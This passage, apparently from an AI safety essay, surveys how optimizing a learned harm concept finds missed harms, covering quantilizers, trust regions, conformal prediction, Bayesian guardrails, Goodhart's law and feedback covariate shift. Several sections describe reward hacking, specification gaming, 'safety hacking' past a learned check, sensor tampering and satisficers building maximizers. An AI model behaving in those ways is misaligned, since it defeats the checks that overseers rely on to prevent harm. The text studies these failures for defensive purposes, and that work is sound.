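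Conservatism can apply to how a system carries out a task as well as to the result. Arbital gives the example of making a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of using nanotechnology. If an unusual method has a large advantage, the system can flag the unusual step and ask a person before taking it. The solvent planner would stop at a plan with 20 units of new solvent and report that it had no examples with more than one. The person then judges one concrete plan, which is much easier than imagining every bad plan in advance, though they may still misjudge it or approve it out of habit.

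A planner could also do harm without taking any step that looks unusual. Suppose people have approved many plans that each release eight units of the old solvent and half a unit of the new one. The planner could carry out such a plan five times in a day and put 42.5 units into the river. If each label describes only one plan, the labels don't identify repetition as unusual.

Arbital's article acknowledges that if people rely on conservatism to contain a powerful search, the search will tend to find any gaps in the definition of "conservative". The central idea may be simple enough to have no gaps, but even a narrow concept could include a few dangerous cases, and a search for the highest score might pick one of them. The article suggests treating an option as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the property that the search is looking for. But every plan a system chooses is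 special in at least one way, because the system chose it, so this rule might flag every plan.

### Satisficing and the cauldron

Another approach, satisficing, is to make the system search less hard and settle for a result that is good enough. Yudkowsky tested the idea on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, retold with a machine that has to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, the machine floods the workshop. Suppose its designers instead give it a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for less, so that extra water doesn't raise the score. There is still some chance that the cauldron isn't full or won't stay full, and the machine might raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling it. A maximizer will do so, for the same reason that the widget factory described earlier took drastic measures to make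 its output more predictable.

The designers could instead let the machine accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. It then doesn't need to flood the workshop, but flooding still meets that threshold, so the outcome depends on how the machine comes up with plans. If one of its routines looks for the plan that takes up the least memory, and flooding is that plan, the workshop floods. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that a machine like this, called a satisficer, may replace itself with a maximizer or build one, because that would also meet the threshold.

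In the solvent example, a planner might settle for any permitted plan that scores at least 9. With at most one unit of new solvent available, a quarter of these plans harm the river. Whether the planner chooses one of them depends on its other criteria, such as cost or speed.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer deals with this by choosing actions randomly. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts with a base distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. When $q = 1$, it copies the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer among the actions the distribution includes.

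Let $D(x)$ be the base probability of action $x$ and $Q(x)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each action in that fraction by $1/q$ at most, so

$$Q(x) \le \frac{D(x)}{q} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(\text{harm}) \le \frac{p}{q},$$

where $p$ is the chance that an action drawn from the base distribution does harm. The same reasoning limits the expected cost of any kind of damage. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most ten times the expected damage of the base distribution, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most a hundred times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

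Suppose the solvent planner's base distribution is uniform over the permitted plans in the labelled range, of which 5% are harmful.

| How the planner chooses | Average score | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any permitted plan at random | 6.0 | 5% |
| Quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ | 8.5 | 10% |
| Quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ | 10.7 | 50% |
| Highest-scoring permitted plan | 12 | 100% |

Both quantilizers do as much harm as the bound allows, because every harmful plan scores above 10 and is therefore in the top tenth. No choice of $q$ brings the bound below 5%, the base distribution's own rate of harm.

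The guarantee also depends on a familiar base distribution. If the factory can buy 20 units of new solvent and the distribution is uniform over all the plans the rule then permits, 75% of those plans are harmful and the bound is almost uninformative. A quantilizer whose base distribution stays within the labelled range never uses more than one unit of new solvent, however much the factory can buy.

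A quantilizer may also be less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer. People rarely respond to a task by building a powerful optimizer, so a distribution based on human behaviour gives that action a very low probability, and the quantilizer can raise it by at most a factor of $1/q$.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing $q$ according to how reliable the learned goal is. If people knew that 5% of ordinary permitted plans were harmful and could tolerate a rate of 10% from the agent, they would set $q$ to 0.5. But the rate among ordinary plans is hard to measure when it includes harms nobody has noticed.

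The bound weakens when a system makes many decisions. The factor of $1/q$ can apply at every step, so three choices with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Actions that are harmless alone can do damage in sequence. Even without such combined effects, a solvent planner that chooses a new plan every day with $q = 0.5$ has only about a 4% chance of going thirty days without harming the river.

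Best-of-$N$ sampling, already used with language models, is close to a quantilizer. A model generates $N$ answers to the same prompt, and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes any given answer at most $N$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so $N$ plays the role of $1/q$. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a version that discards answers that fail a learned safety check, then picks the highest-scoring one left. It calls the result "safety hacking" when the chosen answer passes the check but is unsafe. The risk depends on how often the model generates such answers and on how high the best of them score.

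The solvent planner can sample in the same way. If it draws ten permitted plans from the labelled range and carries out the best, it harms the river about 39% of the time. With a hundred plans, it does so about 98% of the time.

### Tests of quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small simulated grid. Some squares had a true reward of 0.9, and a faulty square appeared to give 1 but gave 0. A standard learning agent (Q-learning) earned a high apparent reward and a low true one. A quantilizing agent earned a similar apparent reward but a much higher true one, though its results varied more. This set-up suits a quantilizer because several good options score nearly as high as the bad one.

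*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with reward-maximizing agents on three simulated tasks whose stated reward differed from the real aim. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest stated reward. In one task, people controlled a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward, but the stated reward was for leaning forward. An agent that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks.

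Plain imitation of all the demonstrations was harder to beat. A quantilizer did substantially better than imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. The quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball. If imitating people works about as well, quantilizing adds risk and little benefit.

Carey also worked out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the true value of an action is the stated reward $U$ plus an unstated part that is never positive, and the demonstrations lose at most $k$ on average through the unstated part. A quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

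$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

A missed harm fits this condition, because it can only make an action worse than its score suggests. If the unstated part can be positive without limit, the guarantee fails, because the good and bad effects of the demonstrations may have cancelled each other out and the quantilizer may keep only the bad ones. In the experiments, though, quantilizing worked best on the hopping task, where the guarantee did not apply, and less well on pinball, where it did apply.

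### Trust regions

Engineers who have never heard of edge instantiation have met the same problem. They often want the cheapest design that meets a requirement, but can only estimate from data whether a design meets it. They train a model on past designs and let an optimizer search for the cheapest one that the model accepts. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues observe in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) that the best solutions often lie at the extremes, where the model has little data and tends to be less accurate. They therefore confine the search to a trust region around the data.

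Their basic trust region is the convex hull of the past cases, which contains every weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

Maragno and colleagues tested this approach on food aid for Syria. The optimizer had to find a cheap supply plan and a daily food basket that met people's nutritional needs and scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for palatability. A simulator provided the true palatability scores, so the researchers could check the models' predictions. They trained six kinds of model and ran each through 100 problems with different prices. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions.

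| Model | Ordinary baskets | Chosen baskets, no trust region | Chosen baskets, with trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Support vector machine | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

A mean squared error of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, half the scale. The gradient-boosting model was typically wrong by about 0.08 on ordinary baskets and by 0.5 on the baskets the optimizer chose using it. The trust region removed most of this extra error, although the decision tree's error was still about four times as large as on ordinary baskets. The neural network was the most accurate throughout, which supports the view that better models help, but without a trust region its error also rose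 more than fiftyfold.

In the solvent example, the convex hull of all the labelled plans limits the new solvent to one unit. If the factory could buy 20 units, the original planner would put 30 units into the river, while a planner confined to this hull would put in 11. That is a large improvement, but 11 units still harm the river because the learned rule was already wrong inside the labelled range.

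A hull of only the approved plans does better. It excludes the harmful corner, and its best plan is $a = 9$, $b = 1$, the best harmless plan in the labelled range. This works because any mixture of two harmless solvent plans is also harmless, which is not true of many real dangers. Bleach and ammonia can each clean a floor safely, but mixing them produces toxic gas, and a convex hull that contains both safe options also contains the mixture. Maragno and colleagues reduce this risk by clustering the data and drawing a separate hull around each cluster, so that the optimizer cannot choose a point in the empty space between clusters.

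They also recognise that a strict hull can be too narrow. When there are many variables, good models usually have to extrapolate, so their method can enlarge the region by a chosen distance. In the food example, true palatability stayed near the required minimum for small enlargements, up to about 0.25 on their scale. In a second study they designed chemotherapy for groups of patients, and the trust region excluded any combination of drugs that no earlier trial had used. This is a sensible precaution for patients, but it prevents the method from discovering a better untried combination. For some groups, the region may contain no treatment that meets the toxicity limits.

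### Cautious estimates of harm

Maragno and colleagues also trained several models on different samples of the data and required most or all of them to accept a solution. Requiring all 25 decision trees, rather than half, to accept a basket raised its true palatability by 11.3% and its cost by 2.5%.

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, wanted at least 90% of the chosen solutions to meet the true requirement, and found that agreement between models was often not enough to achieve this. In a chemical reactor problem, only groups of neural networks came close to 90%, and in a version of the food problem the groups missed it. The researchers instead added a margin to each prediction, based on the model's errors on data they had set aside. A solution had to meet the requirement across the whole margin. This method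 reached 90% in both problems, but made the objective worse by about 7% on the reactor and 1% on the food baskets.

Their guarantee assumes that, among solutions that truly meet the requirement, passing the cautious test does not change how often the margin contains the truth. They say this held approximately in their experiments but could fail if the optimizer moves toward regions where the margins are too small. This could happen when a search selects for errors, as in the example of the ten rivers.

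Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from engineering models to whole theories of the world in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overlook a danger that only the right member sees. If the committee instead acts on the most alarming prediction, it will never underestimate the danger. But then any member with a far-fetched fear can veto everything, so the method ignores theories that the data have made too implausible.

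One version ranks the theories by their probability given the data and keeps a theory $i$ if

$$P(i \mid \text{data}) \ge \alpha \sum_{j\,:\,j \text{ ranks no lower than } i} P(j \mid \text{data}).$$

A guardrail then scores each action by the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to it. Bengio and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ this estimate never falls below the true risk. The result does not require the data to come from a fixed distribution.

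Suppose nobody has labelled any plans that use the new solvent, and the planner considers three theories: the new solvent counts as much as the old one (probability 0.6), it doesn't count at all (0.3), or it counts double (0.1). Consider a plan with eight units of new solvent and no old solvent. It is harmful only under the third theory, so an average over the theories gives a 10% chance of harm. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the guardrail keeps all three theories and treats the plan as certainly harmful. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it drops the third theory and treats the plan as certainly safe. If the new solvent actually counts triple, none of the theories is right and the guarantee does not apply.

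Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls for each setting. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the player rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few levers and the player often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories.

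For large values of $\alpha$, the estimate was usually too low for levers with a true 50% chance of exploding. It was still usually high enough across all levers, because it was usually high enough for the less dangerous ones.

The method can also help against tampering. One theory might be that a sensor reports harm whenever harm occurs, and another that "harm" means only what the sensor records. As long as the sensor works, the data fit both theories equally well. If the guardrail keeps both and the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. The test strip that reacts only to the old solvent is a harder case, because it has been wrong from the start and every label it produces counts against the true theory.

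In practice, the calculations are far too large to do exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate the risk, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in that estimate. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a related danger. It describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind such a guardrail, because the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. The solvent planner makes this kind of mistake when it lacks data on large amounts of new solvent, and a single underestimate of harm may be enough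 to lead a planner that searches for high scores to a harmful plan.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler form of caution to chatbots. It modifies best-of-$N$ sampling by lowering the score of answers the reward model is uncertain about, so an unfamiliar answer needs a much higher initial score than a familiar one to be chosen.

### The price of caution

In the solvent example, we can calculate exactly how much caution lowers the score. Suppose the planner must keep to $a \le 9$ and $b \le 1$. No such plan can put more than ten units into the river, so the rule is safe even though the planner still maximizes, and its best plan scores 11. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ scores slightly less on average and harms the river half the time. The rule does better because whoever wrote it left the right margin, which takes some knowledge of how the new solvent behaves.

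If the factory can buy only one unit of new solvent, the cautious planner loses nothing, because no harmless plan scores more than 11. If it can buy $B$ units, where $B$ is between 1 and 10, the best harmless plan uses all of them and $10 - B$ units of the old solvent, for a score of $10 + B$. The cautious planner still scores 11, so it loses $B - 1$. With ten units available, the best harmless plan uses only the new solvent and scores 20, so the cautious planner loses 9 points, or 45% of the possible score. The loss is therefore largest when the supply is largest, which is also when an unrestricted planner would do the most damage. Managers under pressure from competitors would be most tempted to drop the limit on the new solvent then.

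Asking a person can recover much of this loss. Suppose the planner reports that ten units of new solvent and no old solvent would score 20, and a chemist confirms that this would not harm the river. If the planner adds this plan to the approved examples, their convex hull grows to include every harmless plan, and the planner can safely use the best of them. This works only if the chemist is right. An inspector with the faulty test strip would approve ten units of new solvent, but would also approve twenty, which would harm the river.

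## Whether this differs from ordinary distribution shift

Trust regions and quantilizers keep a planner close to familiar cases, which makes most sense if unfamiliarity causes the missed harms. Distribution shift, a difference between a system's training cases and the cases it later handles, is a routine problem in machine learning with standard remedies. Missed harms at the edge of a learned concept may be just another instance of it, or the search for high scores may create a separate problem that those remedies might not solve.

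The solvent example fits the first view well. The most studied kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, which *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* defines as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. If the factory can suddenly buy 20 units of the new solvent, the plans change but the river reacts to solvent as it did before. The faulty rule also looks like an ordinary failure to generalise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that has learned to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background. Similarly, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that a high score on an imperfect measure goes with real quality early in training, but that the measure breaks down outside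 the training distribution. If this explanation is complete, the solution is to collect labels where the measure breaks down or teach the system to recognise when it has entered such a region.

Supporters of the second view can cite the same example with new solvent limited to one unit. The chosen plan is then harmful even though it lies within the range of the labels and neither the river nor the supply has changed since the labelling.

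### What the new cases depend on

Let $P$ be the distribution of permitted options in the labelled data, $Q$ the distribution of options that the system actually carries out, and $E$ the set of missed harms. If $P$ gives every option some probability, the rate of harm under $Q$ is

$$Q(E) = \sum_{x \in E} \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x) \;\le\; R \cdot P(E), \qquad R = \max_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The harm rate after selection is therefore at most the original error rate times $R$, the largest ratio of new to old probability. The bounds for quantilizers and for Taylor's burrito machine are special cases, with $R = 1/q$ and $R = 2^k$ respectively. The inequality holds whatever produces the new distribution $Q$, so it applies equally to a change in the market and to a search, which counts in favour of the first view.

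In ordinary distribution shift, $Q$ is the same whatever rule $f$ the system learned. Under optimization, $Q$ is a function of $f$, so a system whose learned rule had different mistakes would choose different options.

If we divide the permitted solvent plans into ten equal strips by the amount of old solvent (0 to 1 unit, 1 to 2, and so on), only the last strip contains missed harms, and they make up half of it. Suppose a delivery problem forces the factory to pick its plans at random from a single strip, and the choice of strip is unrelated to the rule's mistakes. The largest ratio is 10, so the harm rate could be as high as 50%, but it averages 5% over the ten strips. A planner that can pick the strip with the highest average score always picks the last one, so its harm rate is 50%.

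An ordinary shift can be just as damaging if it happens to lead towards the errors. Rules tend to be wrong about cases that were rare in training, and those cases become common when conditions change. If the new solvent becomes cheap and the staff start using a lot of it, they will harm the river without any search. So the severity of a failure does not reveal its cause. The effect of changing the rule is a better sign. If the factory replaces $a \le 10$ with $a \le 9$, the planner moves to a different plan, while a delivery problem would leave the factory with the same strip as before.

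### Feedback covariate shift

Researchers who design proteins with machine learning have a name for this dependence. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, consider an engineer who measures some property of a set of proteins, such as how brightly they fluoresce, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to propose a protein that should be brighter than any of them. They want to know how far she can trust the model's prediction for the protein it helped her choose. They call the situation feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

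1. The training data $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, each consisting of an input and its label, are independent draws from one distribution.
2. These data determine a new distribution of inputs, $\tilde P_{X;Z}$, for example through a model trained on them.
3. The test input comes from $\tilde P_{X;Z}$, and its label comes from the same relation between inputs and labels as before.

In standard covariate shift, the new distribution in step 2 does not depend on the training data. The definition fits the solvent planner because its labels determine the rule and the rule determines the plan.

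Adversarial examples are also closely related. These are inputs that somebody has altered to make a model err, such as doctored pictures that fool image classifiers. They too depend on the learned rule, but an adversary searches for any error, while a planner searches for high scores. If every missed harm had a low score, an adversary would still find them and the planner would not. A rule that no adversary could fool would therefore be safe for a planner with the same options, but a less robust rule may also be safe for that planner.

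| Kind of shift | What picks the new cases | Dependence on the learned rule | In the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Outside events | None | The new solvent becomes cheap and staff use more of it |
| Adversarial examples | Someone looking for errors | The errors are the target | A rival designs a harmful plan to pass the rule |
| Feedback covariate shift | A procedure that uses the training data | Any kind | The planner picks the best plan the rule permits |

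Fannjiang and colleagues also adapt a remedy for ordinary shift. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a set of plausible values for a new case. Under covariate shift, statisticians weight each past error by the ratio of that case's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, so that cases resembling the new ones count for more. Fannjiang and colleagues generalise the weights to account for how the design depends on the training data. They prove that a 90% set built in this way contains the true value at least 90% of the time, for any prediction method. They tested the method on fluorescence measurements of all 8,192 combinations of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions, so a measurement existed for any protein the procedure might propose.

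They also describe a simpler method for when data are plentiful. The engineer sets some labelled proteins aside, trains the model on the rest and then treats it as fixed. The held-out proteins played no part in choosing the design, so this is standard covariate shift and the older weights apply. This is a strong point for the first view, because independent labels remove the dependence on the rule's mistakes. But the labels are no longer independent if a planner uses them in its search to decide which plan to carry out.

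Both methods need training data that cover the new cases, and a maximizer makes this condition hard to meet. In a continuous range of plans, it puts all its probability on a single plan, which randomly chosen labelled plans have no chance of matching exactly, so the ratio is infinite. Designs that are merely rare in the training data lead to wide sets. If a designed protein carries more than a tenth of the total weight, a 90% set excludes nothing. Such a set accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it does not help the engineer decide whether to make the protein.

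### Harm without any new kind of case

A search can raise the rate of harm without leaving the labelled range. One example is the solvent planner from the previous section that carries out the best of $n$ random permitted plans. Every candidate uses at most one unit of new solvent, which is within the labelled range, and has a 5% chance of being harmful.

Any plan that scores above 11 is harmful, and 2.5% of the permitted plans score that high. If at least one of them is among the $n$ candidates, the planner will choose a harmful plan, so

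$$P(\text{harm}) \;\ge\; 1 - 0.975^n.$$

The actual chance is higher, because harmful plans that score between 10 and 11 sometimes win too. It cannot exceed $n$ times 5%, because $R$ is at most $n$ here.

| Plans drawn | Chance of harm is at least | Actual chance | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 22% | 39% | 50% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% | 100% |

With few draws, the actual chance is close to the upper limit, so choosing plans by the planner's objective finds missed harms nearly as well as deliberately searching for them would. This is because a plan in this example has to score highly to be harmful at all.

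*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a less tidy case. It simulates a user with a fixed taste who is also drawn towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has already shown. The candidate algorithms differed only in how quickly their recommendations change. A test scored each one by the user's predicted satisfaction, but greatly underestimated the pull of past recommendations. Across 100,000 random settings, the test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting that did best on the test, 0.19, scored 61,099 and gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting, 0.31, gave a true satisfaction of 56,539. The setting chosen by the test was not extreme, since about 29% of the random settings were lower. The paper does not present such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but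 the model shows that selection can go badly wrong in the middle of the range.

For language models, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the outcome of such a selection depends on the two quantities in the inequality above. One is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers, $\varepsilon^2$. The other is coverage, $C$, which is the average ratio between the probability of an answer under the policy that people would like to match and its probability under the original model. For any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of that policy by at least

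$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the typical error is 0.1, the loss is at least 0.1 when $C$ is 16 and at least 0.25 when $C$ is 100. Choosing the best of $N$ can come close to this minimum if $N$ is well chosen and no desirable answer is too rare, but it gets worse once $N$ is too large. Huang and colleagues designed another method that limits how far it favours rare answers, and proved that extra samples do not make it worse. Limiting this preference is an idea from work on ordinary shift, and it also helps against selection.

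### Why distance is a poor guide to error

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a planner's distance from the training data is a poor guide to the danger. It would be a good guide if unfamiliarity caused the errors, but a learned measure can already be badly wrong about common outputs, and a small change may then be enough to exploit it.

Wahi's counterexample has three possible outputs, all truly worth 0. The measure wrongly values the second at 1. The original system produces each output a third of the time, so the measure overrates it by 0.33 on average. One modified system produces the first output 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. A second modified system produces them 33%, 40% and 27% of the time. The usual measure of distance between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

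$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The first modified system is about twenty times as far from the original as the second (0.280 against 0.013). But the measure overrates the second by more (0.40 against 0.15), because the second moved towards the error while the first moved away from it.

A larger example has five outputs whose average true value is 0.31. In one version, the measure overrates two rare outputs, which together make up 4% of what the system produces. Choosing the highest-scoring of several draws raises the true value at first, to a peak of about 0.68 with eight draws, before it falls towards 0.1. In the other version, the measure overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Choosing the higher-scoring of two draws lowers the true value to 0.18, and with ten draws it is close to zero. Selection does not help even at first, because the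 system already produces the overrated output often.

Limiting distance still limits the damage if the measure's errors are bounded. If they all lie in a range of width $M$, a move of KL divergence $d$ can add at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$ to the average error. Wahi points out that a constraint on something else, such as the number of edits to a prompt, gives no such guarantee, because one new line of instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The trust regions and quantilizers of the previous section therefore do not depend on the first view. They restrict how far a search can concentrate on errors, even if unfamiliarity does not cause those errors.

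### A test that leaves nothing out

The railway example from Cross and colleagues removes unfamiliarity altogether. Their test samples uniformly from every state of a finite world, $X$, and accepts any agent whose values differ from people's in at most a share $\beta$ of the states. Suppose people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally. Then the test can admit a catastrophic agent, one that ends in the worst state when it optimizes hard enough, exactly when

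$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

Any tolerance that allows even one disagreement is therefore too loose. For the railway with two switches, the tolerance must be below one state in four. With thirty switches, it must be below about one in a billion, and a check of a million random settings would have only a 0.1% chance of including the one needed for a crash. The test distribution includes that setting and is as likely to produce it as any other. The agent fails because it selects the one state that a random check would almost certainly miss.

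If people consider $k$ states perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, the threshold rises to $(k+1)/|X|$. Either way, the theorems show only that a catastrophic agent can pass the test, not that training will produce one. Estimating that chance requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible value function. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from the tendency of trained models to favour simple functions, but note that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions. A rule that is right about every railway setting except one sounds more complicated than a rule against crashes, so a defender of the first view can reasonably reply that an ordinary learner may never make this mistake.

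### When optimizing a measure helps, does nothing or harms

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study when this is true by writing the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the error. An option can score among the highest on $M$ because it is good or because its error is large, and the tails of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$ determine which is more likely. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential curve.

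| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting ever harder on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve, independent of the goal | The goal keeps improving, though less than the measure does |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Heavy tail | Thinner heavy tail, independent | The measure remains an excellent guide |
| Bounded | Heavy tail, independent | The goal improves, then falls back to its ordinary average |
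| Exponential | Heavy tail, with large errors where the goal is low | The goal falls to its minimum |

In the second row, if the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1, the goal levels off at about 0.9. In the fourth row, extreme scores come almost entirely from error, so the options that get them are no better than options picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results. If the goal has no upper bound, and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail, harder selection raises the goal without limit. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the benefit of selection eventually disappears.

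With independent errors, then, the worst result in the long run is that all the effort is wasted. For selection to make things worse than no selection at all, the errors have to be related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the example in the last row of the table. For a high threshold $m$, the average goal among options with $M > m$ is roughly

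$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. If $\eta = 1$ and $m = 10$, this is about 0.01 for $b = 3$ and 0.0001 for $b = 5$, compared with an average of 1 before any selection. Here the thinner tail does more damage, which reverses the usual warning about heavy tails.

For a learned harm concept, the error is the damage done by missed harms, which the score does not count. In the solvent example with one unit of new solvent, this error has no tail, since no permitted plan exceeds the river's limit by more than one unit. The best permitted plan is still harmful because the error and the score are related. The tail matters more for how bad the outcome can be. More generally, harm and score will be related whenever avoiding harm lowers the score, which was the fifth premise of the argument about edges.

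Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for chatbots and found that their scores mostly appeared to have light tails. Because random samples give little information about the far end of a distribution, they also ran an automated search for text with extreme scores, but it found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true quality in practice.

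Heavy tails also affect which safeguards work. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the original model produces some disastrous output once in a million answers, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The expected damage rises a thousandfold, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, less than a thirtieth of what choosing the better of two ordinary answers can produce. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a family of stricter measures, the Rényi divergences, can limit the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions where a limit on KL divergence fails. The strictest measure in the family is the logarithm of $R$, the largest ratio in the inequality above. Choosing the best of $n$ answers keeps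 this ratio to at most $n$, so it is safer in this respect than a KL penalty.

### Whether labelling and retraining converges

The obvious response to a missed harm is to label it, retrain and search again. In the earlier examples, this was slow when people forbade one small group of plans at a time. A learner that generalizes more broadly can do much better, even though the search still determines which cases get labeled.

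Suppose there are $N$ candidate rules, one of them is true, and people label every chosen option correctly. The planner considers only options that at least half of the remaining rules permit, and discards every rule that a label contradicts. Each time it chooses a harmful option, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong about it and drop out. The total number of harmful choices is therefore at most

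$$\log_2 N.$$

This holds however the planner picks its options, so the dependence between the search and the rule doesn't cause mistakes indefinitely. For the solvent rules $a + cb \le 10$, with 1,001 candidate values of $c$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, the planner would choose at most nine harmful plans. People could catch these too if they labeled each plan before the planner carried it out.

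The weakness of this argument is that $N$ can be very large. If any pattern of safe and dangerous settings is possible on a railway with thirty switches, there are $2^{2^{30}}$ candidate rules and the limit is more than a billion harmful choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about objectives: in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a stand-in for the true reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the stand-in. Retraining therefore works quickly only if the learner's background knowledge has already excluded nearly all the possible rules. Supporters of better learning think that knowledge of human language and concepts excludes them, and the disagreement about convergence is largely about whether they are right.

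Several other things can prevent convergence. The true rule may not be among the candidates, or the labels may be consistently wrong, as with the test strip that reacts only to the old solvent. A rule can also be too strict without anyone finding out, because the planner never proposes the plans it wrongly forbids. Protein engineers meet this problem when they measure new designs and update their models in rounds. According to *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, many pursue only the best predicted design each time, while others also try designs the model is uncertain about, to improve later predictions. Trying uncertain options is reasonable for proteins in a laboratory but could be disastrous for plans that might do serious harm.

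The conditions a model has to handle may also change. Maier and colleagues discuss performativity, in which a model changes the environment that supplies its future data, as a recommendation system does when it alters its users' tastes. Each round of retraining then fits the model to conditions that the previous round has already changed. New options have a similar effect, because the argument above assumes that at least one candidate rule is also right about them.

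### What would show that ordinary remedies are enough

Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by training two rules on separate halves of the labels, letting a planner search with the first, and checking how often each rule wrongly permits the chosen options. If the first rule is wrong much more often, the search is exploiting that rule's particular mistakes. If both do equally badly, the options may be hard to classify for any rule trained on such data, and broader labels are the natural remedy. But equal results would not rule out exploitation, because the search can also exploit mistakes that both rules share, such as ignoring the new solvent.

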